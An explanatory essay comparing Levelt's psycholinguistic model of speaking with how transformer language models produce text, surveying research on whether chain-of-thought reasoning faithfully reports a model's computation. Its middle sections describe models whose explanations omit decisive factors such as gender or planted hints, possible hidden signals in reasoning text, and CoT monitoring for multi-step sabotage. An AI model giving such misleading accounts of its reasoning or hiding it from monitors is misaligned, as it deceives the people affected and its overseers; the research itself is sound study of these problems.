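# Do language models' words report their computation? A comparison with Levelt's model of speaking

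## How speakers and language models produce words

Speech production is the process of turning what a person wants to convey into spoken words. Psycholinguists can't observe this process directly, so they infer how it works largely from slips of the tongue, hesitations and reaction times. An influential account by the Dutch psychologist Willem Levelt divides the process among components. A conceptualiser determines what to say, a formulator finds the words and their sounds, and an articulator moves the mouth.

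Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce sentences, one small piece of text at a time. Nearly all of them use a type of neural network called a transformer. Many now write out some reasoning before they answer, and readers tend to take this text as an account of how the model reached its answer. People also explain their own behaviour, and their explanations are sometimes wrong. Levelt's theory helps in thinking about both cases because it separates what speakers can notice about their own speaking from what they cannot. Nobody based the design of transformers on Levelt's theory, but researchers can record and alter every step of a transformer's computation, which they cannot do with a speaker.

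### Levelt's blueprint of the speaker

In *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, Levelt (1983) asked Dutch-speaking adults to describe patterns of coloured dots connected by lines, clearly enough that a listener could draw each pattern from the tape. One of them said "van witte stip rechts eh linksaf naar blauwe stip" ("from white dot right, uh, left to blue dot"). This is one of 959 self-corrections on the tapes. It is a very ordinary one, but producing it involved every part of the blueprint.

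The conceptualiser first works out what the speaker will say. Levelt (1999), in *Producing spoken language*, divides this work into macroplanning and microplanning. Macroplanning selects each piece of information and puts the pieces in order. A speaker describing a dot pattern can see all the dots at once but has to mention them one at a time, so they need to choose an order. Levelt (1995), in *The ability to speak*, found that people did this by a few simple rules. They followed a connected line from dot to dot, took the simplest branch first at a junction, and returned to the most recent unfinished junction when a path ended. The speaker in the example presumably went from the white dot to the blue one because a line joined them.

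Microplanning puts that piece of information into a form that language can express. The speaker sees a line running off to one side, and to talk about it they need a relation between two things and a point of view. About two thirds of the speakers described one pattern as if moving their gaze over the page (up, up, right), and the rest as if walking through the pattern and taking turns (straight, straight, right). The last move in that pattern is "left" for the first group and "right" for the second. Either way, the direction has to become what Levelt calls a lexical concept, a concept for which the language has a word. Dutch and English have the lexical concepts LEFT and RIGHT. Tzeltal, a Mayan language, has only a broader one that Levelt writes as TRAVERSE, so a Tzeltal speaker looking at the same dots would have to prepare something different to say.

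The result is the preverbal message, the content the speaker will express, before any choice of words. Levelt lists four kinds of information in it. For the dots, these would be the referents (two dots), a predication about them (the route leads from one to the other, leftwards), modifiers (white, blue) and a mood (declarative, because the speaker is asserting something). "Preverbal" is a slightly misleading name, since the message already consists of concepts that Dutch has words for. The conceptualiser is the component that psychologists understand least. Levelt calls it an oversimplification to treat the choice of content as one coherent process, separable from the rest of human intelligence.

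The formulator turns the message into words, grammar and sound form. (Levelt's 1999 chapter no longer groups these operations under that name, though it keeps the operations and their order.) It begins with lemmas. A lemma is a word's entry for meaning and grammar, which the formulator retrieves before the word's sound; later versions of the theory move the meaning into the lexical concept and leave the lemma with the grammar. An active concept passes activation to its own lemma and also to related concepts, which pass some on to theirs, so LEFT activates the lemma for "right" a little as well. In a model by Levelt's colleague Ardi Roelofs, the chance of selecting a lemma at any instant is its share of the total activation:

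P(left) = a(left) / [a(left) + a(right) + a(every other active lemma)]

As an invented example, if "left" had nine units of activation, "right" had one and no other word had any, a speaker would select "right" one time in ten. Real speakers choose wrongly less than once in a thousand words. The 1995 article uses the rule that a word's chance of selection is its share of the total activation to explain slips such as "don't burn your toes", where the speaker meant fingers. According to the 1999 chapter, Roelofs's original model also checked that the lemma fitted the intended concept, so it never selected a wrong word. Only the version without this check can explain the slip "rechts".

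Each lemma has grammatical requirements. "Naar" (to) must be followed by a noun phrase, and the gender of "stip" (dot) makes the adjective "witte" rather than "wit". The formulator combines the lemmas to meet these requirements, which Levelt compares to solving simultaneous equations. It does this regardless of whether the result makes sense, so a speaker can produce a grammatical sentence like "Seymour sliced the knife with a salami".

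The formulator next builds the sound form. It retrieves a word's consonants and vowels separately from its stress pattern and combines them into syllables as it goes, across word boundaries where necessary, so "demand it" becomes de-man-dit. The minister who said "with this wing I thee red" instead of "with this ring I thee wed" had the right words in the right order but swapped two sounds. The speaker can experience the finished plan as inner speech. The articulator then carries out the plan with the lungs, larynx, tongue and lips, producing ten to fifteen consonants and vowels a second.

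The components work in parallel, each starting before the previous one has finished. Levelt compares this overlap to the tiles of a roof. While the speaker is pronouncing "from white dot", the formulator may be putting the direction into words and the conceptualiser may be planning what to say about the next dot. People speak at two or three words a second, which leaves little time for the components to work one after another.

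Then the speaker notices "rechts". The last part of the blueprint is the comprehension system, which people also use to understand each other. Levelt's *Relations between Speech Production and Speech Perception* describes the blueprint as essentially feedforward, with two feedback loops into comprehension, one through speech uttered aloud and one through inner speech. Through either loop, the comprehension system arrives at RIGHT, which doesn't match the LEFT in the message. The speaker breaks off, says "uh", and then says "linksaf".

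That is most likely how the utterance came about, though we can't confirm it from the recording. When speakers swap one direction or colour word for another, Levelt thinks it more probable that the message was correct and the formulator activated the wrong word, but he grants that one can never be completely sure what the speaker meant to begin with. Perhaps this speaker misread the pattern or started from the other point of view, so that the message briefly did contain RIGHT, and the recording would sound the same. Asking the speaker might not help much either, because Levelt holds that people can attend to the message they are preparing and to their inner and overt speech, but hardly or not at all to what one step inside the formulator passes to the next.

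### How a transformer produces a token

Now suppose a language model has to continue the text "From the white dot, go". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for readers with no background in machine learning, and the outline here follows that description.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers.

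This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Large models have dozens of layers in a fixed order. A layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network, and its effect on the vector h is a sum:

h after the layer = h before it + what attention adds + what the feed-forward network adds

At the start, the vector h encodes little more than the token at this position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the Claude models, reports that by the last layer the model's prediction of the next token can be read directly from h. Researchers call a model's intermediate states activations, and the value of h at one layer and one position is one such activation.

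The feed-forward network works on each position by itself. Attention is what brings in information from elsewhere in the text, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as an individual among language models, sets out how. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every position a head computes a key and a value, both vectors, and for the current position also a query. It compares the query with the keys of all positions so far, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

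output of the head = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The result goes into the residual stream at the current position. At "go", a head might give most of its weight to "white" and "dot", carrying over what earlier layers computed at those positions. The architecture lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions.

Keys and values for earlier positions do not change as the text grows, so the software computes them once and stores them in a key-value cache, which later positions read through attention. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) gives the count of stored numbers per token as twice the number of layers, times the number of key-value heads in each layer, times the size of each head. With 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and a head size of 128, that is 65,536 numbers per token. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* also argues that the cache contains no information beyond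 the residual stream, because every key and value is a function of the stream at its layer. Deleting the cache and running the whole text through again would give the same results, but more slowly.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

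T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. If "left" scored 4, "right" 2 and "up" 1, with everything else negligible, then at temperature 1 their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The software then samples one token at random with these probabilities. The model would therefore write "right" about one time in nine, although "left" had the highest score. This would not mean that anything had gone wrong in the layers. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score. Experimenters use both settings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, Lindsey (2026) took the transcripts in the figures at temperature 0 and ran the systematic comparisons at temperature 1.

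The sampled token then joins the end of the text, and the model runs again. A paragraph of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs. If the sampled token is "right", the next run starts from a text ending in "right". The model can then write "sorry, left", but it cannot delete "right", and the activations at earlier positions do not change. *Curved Inference* (2025) describes them as frozen.

In a chat, the user's messages and the model's replies form one continuous text, and the model processes all of it in the same way. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, contrast this with theories of human language, in which speaking and understanding are much less alike. The contrast with Levelt is somewhat weaker, since he thinks that speakers and listeners use the same network from the lemmas upward and separate ones for sound. Marklová and colleagues also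 tested whether a model with only one mechanism would still treat writing and reading differently. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, then fed the same poems back under different instructions and measured how much the probability of each token changed. The average change was 0.010 when the new instruction was another request to write the poem, and 0.034 when it was a request to rate it. With four writing prompts and three rating prompts, the ratio between the two fell to about 1.8. A gap appeared in all five small open models they tried, so the role that a prompt assigns alters the computation, even though the mechanism is the same.

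### What training adds

How a layer changes a vector depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use. In pretraining, the developer sets these weights by running huge amounts of text through the model and adjusting them in small steps, each of which makes the actual next token slightly more probable. The model learns to continue almost any kind of text, which includes learning grammar, many facts, and how people talk about themselves. Lindsey points out that the training text includes demonstrations of introspection, so a model can learn to write like someone examining their own mind whether or not it introspects.

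A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. Marklová and colleagues used a Llama model of this kind, and it tended not to write a poem until they presented the request as an exchange between a user and an assistant. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good replies and reward it for replies that people or automatic checks rate highly, until it answers questions, follows instructions, declines some requests and keeps a fairly steady character. *Verbalizable Representations* compared a model before and after post-training using the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words an activation disposes the model to say. After post-training, the assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, appeared while the model was still processing the user's message.

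Post-training also affects how readily a model talks about itself. Lindsey tested pairs of Claude models with the same pretraining but different post-training. Some of the older public versions tended to decline exercises about their internal states, and variants trained not to refuse did better. So a model's refusal to answer such questions is weak evidence that it has nothing to report. A prompt has no such lasting effect. It changes only the context and the activations, whereas pretraining sets the weights (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025).

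Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408, and then give 408 as its answer. The model produces these lines token by token, through the loop already described, and each token is added to its input. When the model computes the answer, attention can therefore draw on "340" and "68". A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the computation uses them.

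### Reading and altering activations

Lincroft and colleagues distinguish between observing and intervening as ways to study what happens between a model's input and output. One tool for observing is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether the next direction will be left or right. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene by changing something and seeing what happens.

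Patching means replacing some activations in one run with those from another run to see how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues give an example with three runs. In the first two, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the researcher uses the Colosseum text again but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now writes "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the answer in this setting. If it still writes "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. In practice, researchers try many layers, positions and pairs of texts before drawing conclusions.

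Concept injection means adding a vector that represents a concept to a model's activations. To make a vector for text in capitals, Lindsey recorded activations on a prompt in capitals and subtracted those on a control prompt. Adding this vector to the residual stream during an unrelated conversation puts the concept into the computation without mentioning it in the text. A prefill, by contrast, is text that someone else places in the model's reply, which the model then continues as though it had written that text itself.

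The table shows the two processes side by side. The two entries in a row concern the same question but may have nothing else in common.

| | Levelt's speaker | Transformer language model |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Lexical concepts, lemmas, speech sounds, syllables | Tokens outside; vectors inside |
| Stages | Conceptualiser, formulator, articulator, overlapping in time | The same fixed series of layers for every token, then scores and sampling |
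| Feedback | Inner and overt speech pass through the comprehension system | Each sampled token returns as input; later positions also read stored keys and values |
| What an outsider can observe | Speech, pauses, slips, reaction times, brain activity at coarse resolution | The text and, with access to the model, every activation, which researchers can also change and rerun |

In practice, the two cases differ most in the last row. When the speaker with the dots corrects "right" to "left", a listener has to guess whether the slip was in the message or in the choice of word. When a model gives 408 and says it added 340 and 68, researchers with access can look at the activations that preceded the answer, alter them, and run the model again. But they would first have to know what would make the model's account of how it reached the answer true.

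## What it means for words to report a computation faithfully

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason or reasoning step matches what in fact produced the output. If a model writes "17 × 20 is 340" on the way to 408, the arithmetic is correct, but the line is faithful only if the model used that step to reach its answer. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate the two with an imaginary system that highlights parts of its input to explain its answers. The system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the answers that came with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights had nothing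 to do with how the system reached those answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers not to ask people whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree. Any explanation simpler than the computation loses information, so a critic can always find some input for which the explanation doesn't match the computation.

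It is harder to say what a model's reasoning process is. Two models can make the same predictions but reason differently, just as two pupils may agree on every multiplication although one works out the products and the other has memorised them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Taken literally, this assumption implies that a method is unfaithful if it correctly gives different explanations for the two pupils.

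A report can be faithful without listing every step. An account of how a model got 408 can mention 340 and 68 and leave out the billions of operations inside the layers, since nobody would want a list of them. But an account of a hiring decision is misleading if it leaves out the factor that settled it, even if every factor it mentions played some part.

### Access, expression and causal use

Levelt's theory helps with only part of this, the step from message to words. For speakers to report their own reasoning, the conceptualiser must also get true information about it, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it can. Suppose the speaker with the dots explains, "I said 'right' because I was already thinking of the next turn." That message may have been a guess, even if the formulator put it into words perfectly.

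It therefore helps to separate three relations, since any one of them can fail while the others hold. Access means that a given part of a computation is available to be put into words. Expression means that the model's words match the available content. Causal use means that later computation depends on the words already written.

A speaker who is asked how the word "linksaf" came to mind can't report it, however articulate they are, because it happened inside the formulator, which is largely closed to attention. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure of access in a language model, using earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, and another part calculated. When asked how it got the answer, the model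 described adding digit by digit and carrying, and didn't mention the lookup table. The model probably had no access to its own method and described the one schools teach, although the experiment doesn't rule out that the information was available but unused.

The slip "rechts" is a failure of expression if the message did contain LEFT. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe a comparable case in language models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They told small Llama and Gemma models that a Stanford professor favoured an answer the model had not chosen, then examined written reasoning that contained no word such as "Stanford" or "professor". Using the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into scores for words, they found hint-related words among the top five candidates at some positions, often near the word "answer", after "however", or at the number that opens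 a reasoning step. The information was therefore present in a form close to words but did not appear in the text. The researchers' ability to read it does not prove that the model could have reported it.

A failure of causal use need not be a fault, because a report can be true without having influenced what it describes. Suppose a driver turns left because the road ahead is closed, and says so a minute later. The report is true, but it had no influence on the turn. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case from work by Lanham and colleagues. A model had explained that √144 is 12 because 12 × 12 is 144, and it still answered 12 after the researchers deleted that step. The model may well have relied on the fact that 12 × 12 is 144, but it didn't need to write it down.

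### What each kind of test measures

Researchers cannot compare an explanation with "the reasoning" directly, so they use substitutes, and these bear on different relations.

| What researchers do | What it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete written reasoning and see whether the answer changes | Causal use | Whether the words match the rest of the computation |
| Add a cue that changes the answer and see whether the model mentions it | Access and expression together | Which of the two failed if the model does not mention the cue |
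| Read activations and compare them with the text | Expression, and one precondition of access | Whether the model uses what the activations contain |
| Alter activations and see whether the answer changes | What produced the answer | Whether the model could put it into words |

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the mixture of substitutes as one reason verdicts on faithfulness vary across tasks and models. Even tests in the same row differ. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that removing steps tests whether a model needs its reasoning, whereas inserting an error tests whether the reasoning constrains what the model writes next. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) adds that tests of the whole text don't show how much the model depends on each step. An edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write, and the model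 may then answer oddly because the text is unusual.

A cue can affect an answer by two routes, directly or by way of the reasoning that the model writes, and Zaman and Srivastava measured each. Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model writes for it, let x′ and c′ be the same with the cue added, and let p be the probability of the answer that the cue favours:

direct effect = average of p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

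indirect effect = average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

In a made-up example, p is 0.10 with no cue, 0.30 when the cue appears only in the question, and 0.35 when the model sees the question without the cue, followed by the reasoning it wrote under the cue's influence. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.25. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed from zero for every model and task, although none of the reasoning mentioned the hint. The reasoning therefore met the criterion of causal use but not that of expression.

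Research on activations has found a gap between the third and fourth rows. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between what the internal states carry and what the text expresses as the reasoning proceeds. The two followed more similar paths in faithful cases, especially near the end. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that were active both when a model reasoned in writing and when it answered directly. They removed these shared concepts and measured how far the answer's probability fell. A good match between the two sets of concepts did not reliably mean a large fall, so similarity alone is weak evidence that the concepts behind the text drive the answer.

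### Why "question, reasoning, answer" is not the definition

Some researchers make causal use the heart of the matter. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), reasoning is faithful when the question influences the answer through the written reasoning, with no shortcut around it:

question → written reasoning → answer

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected to this scheme in a 2024 essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. The text can be faithful even if the answer doesn't depend on it, because the model may settle an easy question before writing anything. The text and the answer can then both accurately report the same earlier computation, like the driver's remark about the closed road. An answer can also depend entirely on text that is unfaithful. For example, a model could write an argument that the answer is A because of B, while the choice of words carries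 a hidden signal that the answer is A because of C. A reader would then infer the wrong reason. nostalgebraist expects such hidden signals only where training gives models a strong incentive to conceal their reasoning.

The essay also gives a reason to doubt that models should always fit the scheme. If a machine took over a person's voice, made them say "Paris is in France, the French all speak Italian, so the main language of Paris is...", and then let them finish, they could say "Italian", which is false but consistent with the earlier words, or "French", which is true but contradicts them. In an experiment that plants errors in a model's reasoning, the true answer counts as unfaithful.

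### A formal definition

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, define faithfulness without any such diagram. They asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

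Their definition compares two numbers for each concept C in a question x. The first is the causal effect, which is how much the model's answers change when C changes:

CE(x, C) = average over other values of C of D(answers to the changed question ‖ answers to x)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, which is zero when they are identical. For the nurse question, swapping the genders gives an effect of about 0.42. The second number is the effect that the explanations imply:

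EE(x, C) = average over all values of C of P(the explanation cites C as a reason)

For gender this is zero. The model's faithfulness on x is the correlation between CE and EE across all the concepts in the question. It is high when explanations mostly mention the concepts that matter and leave out the rest.

One of Matton and colleagues' test questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which is incompetent. For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64, but the explanations never cited it. The tasks the men were doing and the event they had signed up for each had an effect of 0.03. The explanations always cited the tasks and never cited the event. Across these three factors, the plain correlation between effect and how often the explanations cited the factor is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34, using a statistical model that pools information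 across questions. Over 30 questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, with wide and overlapping margins of uncertainty. These scores don't show what the explanations left out. GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out the influence of social bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out an apparent reluctance to judge people once the question mentioned their social identity.

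This definition covers access and expression together, but not causal use. It also covers which parts of the input affected the answer, but not what the model did with them. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 would meet the definition, because both numbers affect the answer and the account mentions them.

### The dispute over the standard

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is not an explanation unless someone has checked it by other means. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 217 relied on it as an account of the model's internal computation, as did 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. Their standard requires that each step make a difference to the answer, that the answer depend on the stated reasoning, that the text disclose all the critical causes, and that the steps be sound. Reasoning can therefore pass a test of whether its steps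 affect the answer and still fail this standard, because the text may omit other critical causes.

Soundness fits poorly in this list and is better kept apart from faithfulness, because a faithful account of bad reasoning has to include the bad reasoning. In the 2025 version of the paper, Barez and colleagues required faithful reasoning to be procedurally correct. In the 2026 version, they say this is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but they still call the four criteria jointly necessary.

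Zaman and Srivastava reply that much of the evidence against chain of thought shows incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. A text has to compress a computation that runs in parallel across many components, and a cue may be lost in the process. To test this, they drew many samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 explanations would mention the cue. With the professor's hint, that chance was close to 90 per cent for the Gemma model but below half for the two Llama models. With subtler or more hidden cues, extra samples hardly raised it. These results support the reply only modestly, because they show that a model can sometimes mention a cue, while a user normally reads just one explanation. In their 2026 version, Barez and colleagues accept that cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness but answer that any notable amount of it is still dangerous.

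METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks instead whether written reasoning is informative enough for people to monitor the models that produce it. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treats this reasoning as a tool that models use for problems too long to solve without writing. The researchers gave models maths problems that they could not solve unaided, together with clues to the answers, so a right answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some clues were also too complicated to work out without writing. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found three in which a model may have both left out its steps and failed to mention the clue.

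METR used a relaxed standard of faithfulness for this figure. If the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", a model may write that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, get 16, add 7 and answer 23. METR counts this as faithful because the text contains every major step, even though the remark about the dream is false. The prompt METR used to make the models rely on the clues was unnatural and could have made them mention the clues more often. METR therefore tried other prompts designed to make the models hide what they were doing, and the results held up under modest pressure of this kind.

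METR's evidence is encouraging for someone watching for sabotage that takes many steps to plan, because the model has to write out its reasoning to form the plan, and that text reveals it. A rejected applicant for the nursing job needs an explanation that includes the decisive factor. The model could use that factor without any written reasoning, and an explanation that included every other factor would still mislead the applicant.

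### Systems with a separate reasoner and speaker

Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025) cite Levelt in *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* and separate thinking from speaking in a way that recalls his blueprint. One language model, the reasoner, writes ordinary chain of thought. A second, smaller model rewords it in short sentences suited to speech, and a synthesiser reads them aloud. The smaller model receives the user's question and the reasoner's text, but none of the reasoner's activations. Even if it rewords the text faithfully, its speech can report the reasoner's computation only as faithfully as the text does. If the reasoner wrote that it added 36 and 59 by carrying digits, but had computed the sum another way, the smaller model could not correct it.

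Woo and colleagues say the rewording leaves content and logic unchanged. Their results mostly support this, but accuracy sometimes changed. On college-level science problems, it fell from 50.7 per cent in one reasoner's text to 47.4 per cent in the reworded answers. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, it rose from 17.95 to 22.25 per cent with a Llama model as the reasoner. Rewording alone cannot correct a wrong answer, and Woo and colleagues think the speaker also used facts from its own training, which made some of its answers better than the reasoner's but less faithful to them.

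*Mind-Paced Speaking* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs reasoning and speaking at the same time. The "Formulation Brain" does the reasoning, so despite its name it is closer to Levelt's conceptualiser than to his formulator. The "Articulation Brain" chooses the words. Both are copies of one model with the same weights. The Formulation Brain passes on its reasoning in segments of 80 tokens, and the Articulation Brain continues from the reasoning received so far and the words it has already produced.

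In the fastest setting, the speaker begins before it has received any thoughts. In one question, Robin's hair is 16 inches long, he cuts off 11 inches, and it then grows by 12. The speaker opens with "Robin's hair started at 16 inches. He cut off 11", which only repeats the question and cannot be a report of the reasoner's thoughts. Later the reasoner writes that 5 + 12 = 17, and the speaker then says the hair is 17 inches long. The speaker may be reporting the reasoner's result, but it could also have worked out 17 by itself, since a version of the model that answers with no written thoughts gets 70.6 per cent of such spoken maths questions right, compared with 92.8 per cent in the fastest setting. To find out which happened, Wu and colleagues would have to change the 17 in the reasoner's text and see whether the speaker's answer changes.

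## What human speakers have in mind before the words

We can't read a person's preverbal message the way we can read what the reasoner passes to the speaker in a system such as *Mind-Paced Speaking*. Psychologists infer that such messages exist from moments when speaking partly fails, as when someone knows what they mean but can't find the word, or says a word that doesn't fit what they mean.

In *A theory of lexical access in speech production*, Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer (1999) argue that speakers choose a lemma before they retrieve its sounds, and that the sounds do not influence that choice. If this is right, speakers should sometimes choose a lemma but fail to retrieve its sounds.

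### Meaning and grammar without the sound

When a word is on the tip of their tongue, people know what they want to say and feel sure there is a word for it, but they can't produce it. Vigliocco, Antonini and Garrett (1997), in *Grammatical Gender Is on the Tip of Italian Tongues*, used such moments to find out how much of the word a speaker already has. They read definitions of 54 Italian nouns to 60 students in Trieste and asked for the words. Students who couldn't think of a word had to guess its gender, number of syllables and any of its letters. They then saw the word and said whether it was the one they had been looking for.

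Italian suits this question because every noun is masculine or feminine, and for objects and abstract things the gender has nothing to do with meaning. "Sasso" and "pietra" both mean stone, but the first is masculine and the second feminine. Someone who knew only the meaning they wanted to express would have to guess the gender. The students' gender answers were right 84 per cent of the time when they later recognised the word as the one they had been looking for, and 53 per cent of the time when they did not, which is about what guessing would give.

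For nouns whose endings don't reveal their gender, the figures were 80 and 49 per cent. When the students reported nothing about the word's sound, they were 80 and 52 per cent. So the students probably weren't just working out the gender from a remembered ending, though Italian endings often reveal it. They had the content and knew something about the word's grammar but didn't yet have its sound, which in Levelt's terms means they had retrieved the lemma.

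Caramazza and Miozzo (1997), in *The relation between syntactic and phonological knowledge in lexical access*, dispute that speakers reach a word's sound only through its lemma. They asked Italian speakers for the gender and first sound of words on the tip of their tongue, and the speakers did better than chance on both. If speakers could reach the sound only through the lemma, those who knew the first sound should have been more likely to know the gender. Caramazza and Miozzo found no such correlation, and they propose a model without a separate level for lemmas. They do accept that speakers select a word by its meaning before they retrieve its sounds, so the dispute is only about how many steps lie between content and sound.

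Slips of the tongue suggest a similar order. When speakers exchange two whole words, as in "Seymour sliced the knife with a salami", the words nearly always belong to the same grammatical class and usually don't sound alike. When they exchange two sounds, as in "with this wing I thee red", the words are close together, often belong to different classes and often do sound alike. Schriefers, Meyer and Levelt (1990), in *Exploring the Time Course of Lexical Access in Language Production*, take this as a sign that the two kinds of slip happen at different levels, one for meaning and grammar and one for sound. Speakers also replace single words with others that are related in meaning, as when someone asked for "something for my shoulders" and meant elbows, or similar in sound, as when someone had "whipped cream on my mushroom" and meant moustache.

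Among slips of the tongue, blends are perhaps the best evidence that what a speaker has in mind before choosing words is not itself a word. In a blend, the speaker merges two words that would both have fit, such as "stummy" from "stomach" and "tummy". The speaker seems to have had one thing in mind and two words for it. If that thing had already been the word "tummy", it would be hard to explain where the "st" came from.

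### Timing the retrieval of a word

Slips and tip-of-the-tongue states are failures, and normal speaking could work differently. Schriefers, Meyer and Levelt therefore timed people who were naming things successfully. Their subjects were 48 Dutch students, who named 16 simple drawings as fast as they could while ignoring a word in their headphones. For a drawing of a dog, an English version of the experiment might use "cat" (related in meaning), "doll" (which begins with the same sounds) or "roof" (unrelated). The students also named each drawing in silence and with the neutral word "blanco" ("blank"). One group of 16 heard the words 150 milliseconds before the drawing appeared, a second group heard them as it appeared, and a third 150 milliseconds afterwards. These are the average naming times in milliseconds:

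| Word in the headphones | 150 ms before the drawing | At the same time | 150 ms after the drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 629 | 656 | 609 |
| Related in meaning | 668 | 668 | 614 |
| Related in sound | 629 | 609 | 547 |

An early word related in meaning slowed the students by 39 milliseconds compared with an unrelated one. At the two later times, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Words related in sound had no effect early on, but at the later times they sped up naming by 47 and then 62 milliseconds.

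Levelt's theory attributes the delay to competition between lemmas. The drawing of a dog already activates "cat" a little, so hearing "cat" makes it a stronger competitor than "roof". Hearing "doll" helps because it activates sounds the speaker is about to need. On this reading, the students first chose a word by its meaning and assembled its sounds a fraction of a second later.

The delay could also have come from an earlier step, since hearing "cat" might make it harder to recognise a drawing of a dog. To check, Schriefers and colleagues gave 20 other students the same drawings and related words, but had them press a button to show whether they had seen each drawing before instead of naming it. The students took 640 milliseconds with related words and 645 with unrelated ones, so the related words didn't slow them down. The delay in naming therefore seems to arise when people look for a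 word, not when they recognise the drawing.

Later findings on when sound effects begin are not entirely consistent, according to *Writing words from pictures*, which reviews this research. But brain recordings by Van Turennout, Hagoort and Brown (1998) support the order, since they indicate that speakers retrieve a noun's gender before its sounds. Caramazza and Miozzo's objection applies here too, because the naming times show that meaning comes before sound but can't show whether a separate lemma comes in between.

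### Easier words and compulsory distinctions

If the content comes first, the words can fail to match it. Outright slips are rare, but counts of them include only errors that somebody notices. If a speaker has a kitten in mind and says "cat", nothing sounds wrong, so the mismatch is likely to go uncounted.

To test whether people do this, researchers need to know speakers' message without inferring it from the word they chose. Koranda, Zettersten and MacDonald (2022), in *Good-Enough Production*, did this by teaching students eight nonsense words, such as "pim" and "blit", for eight compass directions 45 degrees apart. The students practised four of the words four times as often as the others. They then played a game in which an arrow showed where treasure lay, and they typed one of the words to send a team of elves there. On the critical trials, the arrow pointed between the directions of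 a well-practised word and a less-practised one, always at least 2 degrees closer to one of them. In the first two experiments, the score depended mainly on accuracy and only slightly on speed, so players gained little by typing the easier word quickly.

The players still stretched the well-practised words to cover more distant directions. In the first experiment, they used a well-practised word as readily as a rare one even when the arrow was 3.1 degrees further from the well-practised word's direction. This difference was 7.2 degrees in the second experiment, which arranged the words differently on the compass, and 6.0 degrees in the third, where players saw their score only after every eighth trial. Perhaps the players had become more familiar with some directions than with others, so a fourth experiment showed them every direction equally often in training. The difference was then 3.8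 degrees. In all, 181 people took part.

Forgetting could also explain the effect, since a player who can't remember "pim" has to type something else. In the first three experiments, the effect remained among players who could still name all eight directions at the end. In the fourth, it was smaller in this group (33 of 43 players) and no longer statistically significant, so forgetting may explain part of it there. The players were also typing words they had only just learned, and no one knows whether the effect is as large in everyday speech. Koranda and colleagues want to see it tested in speaking and signing.

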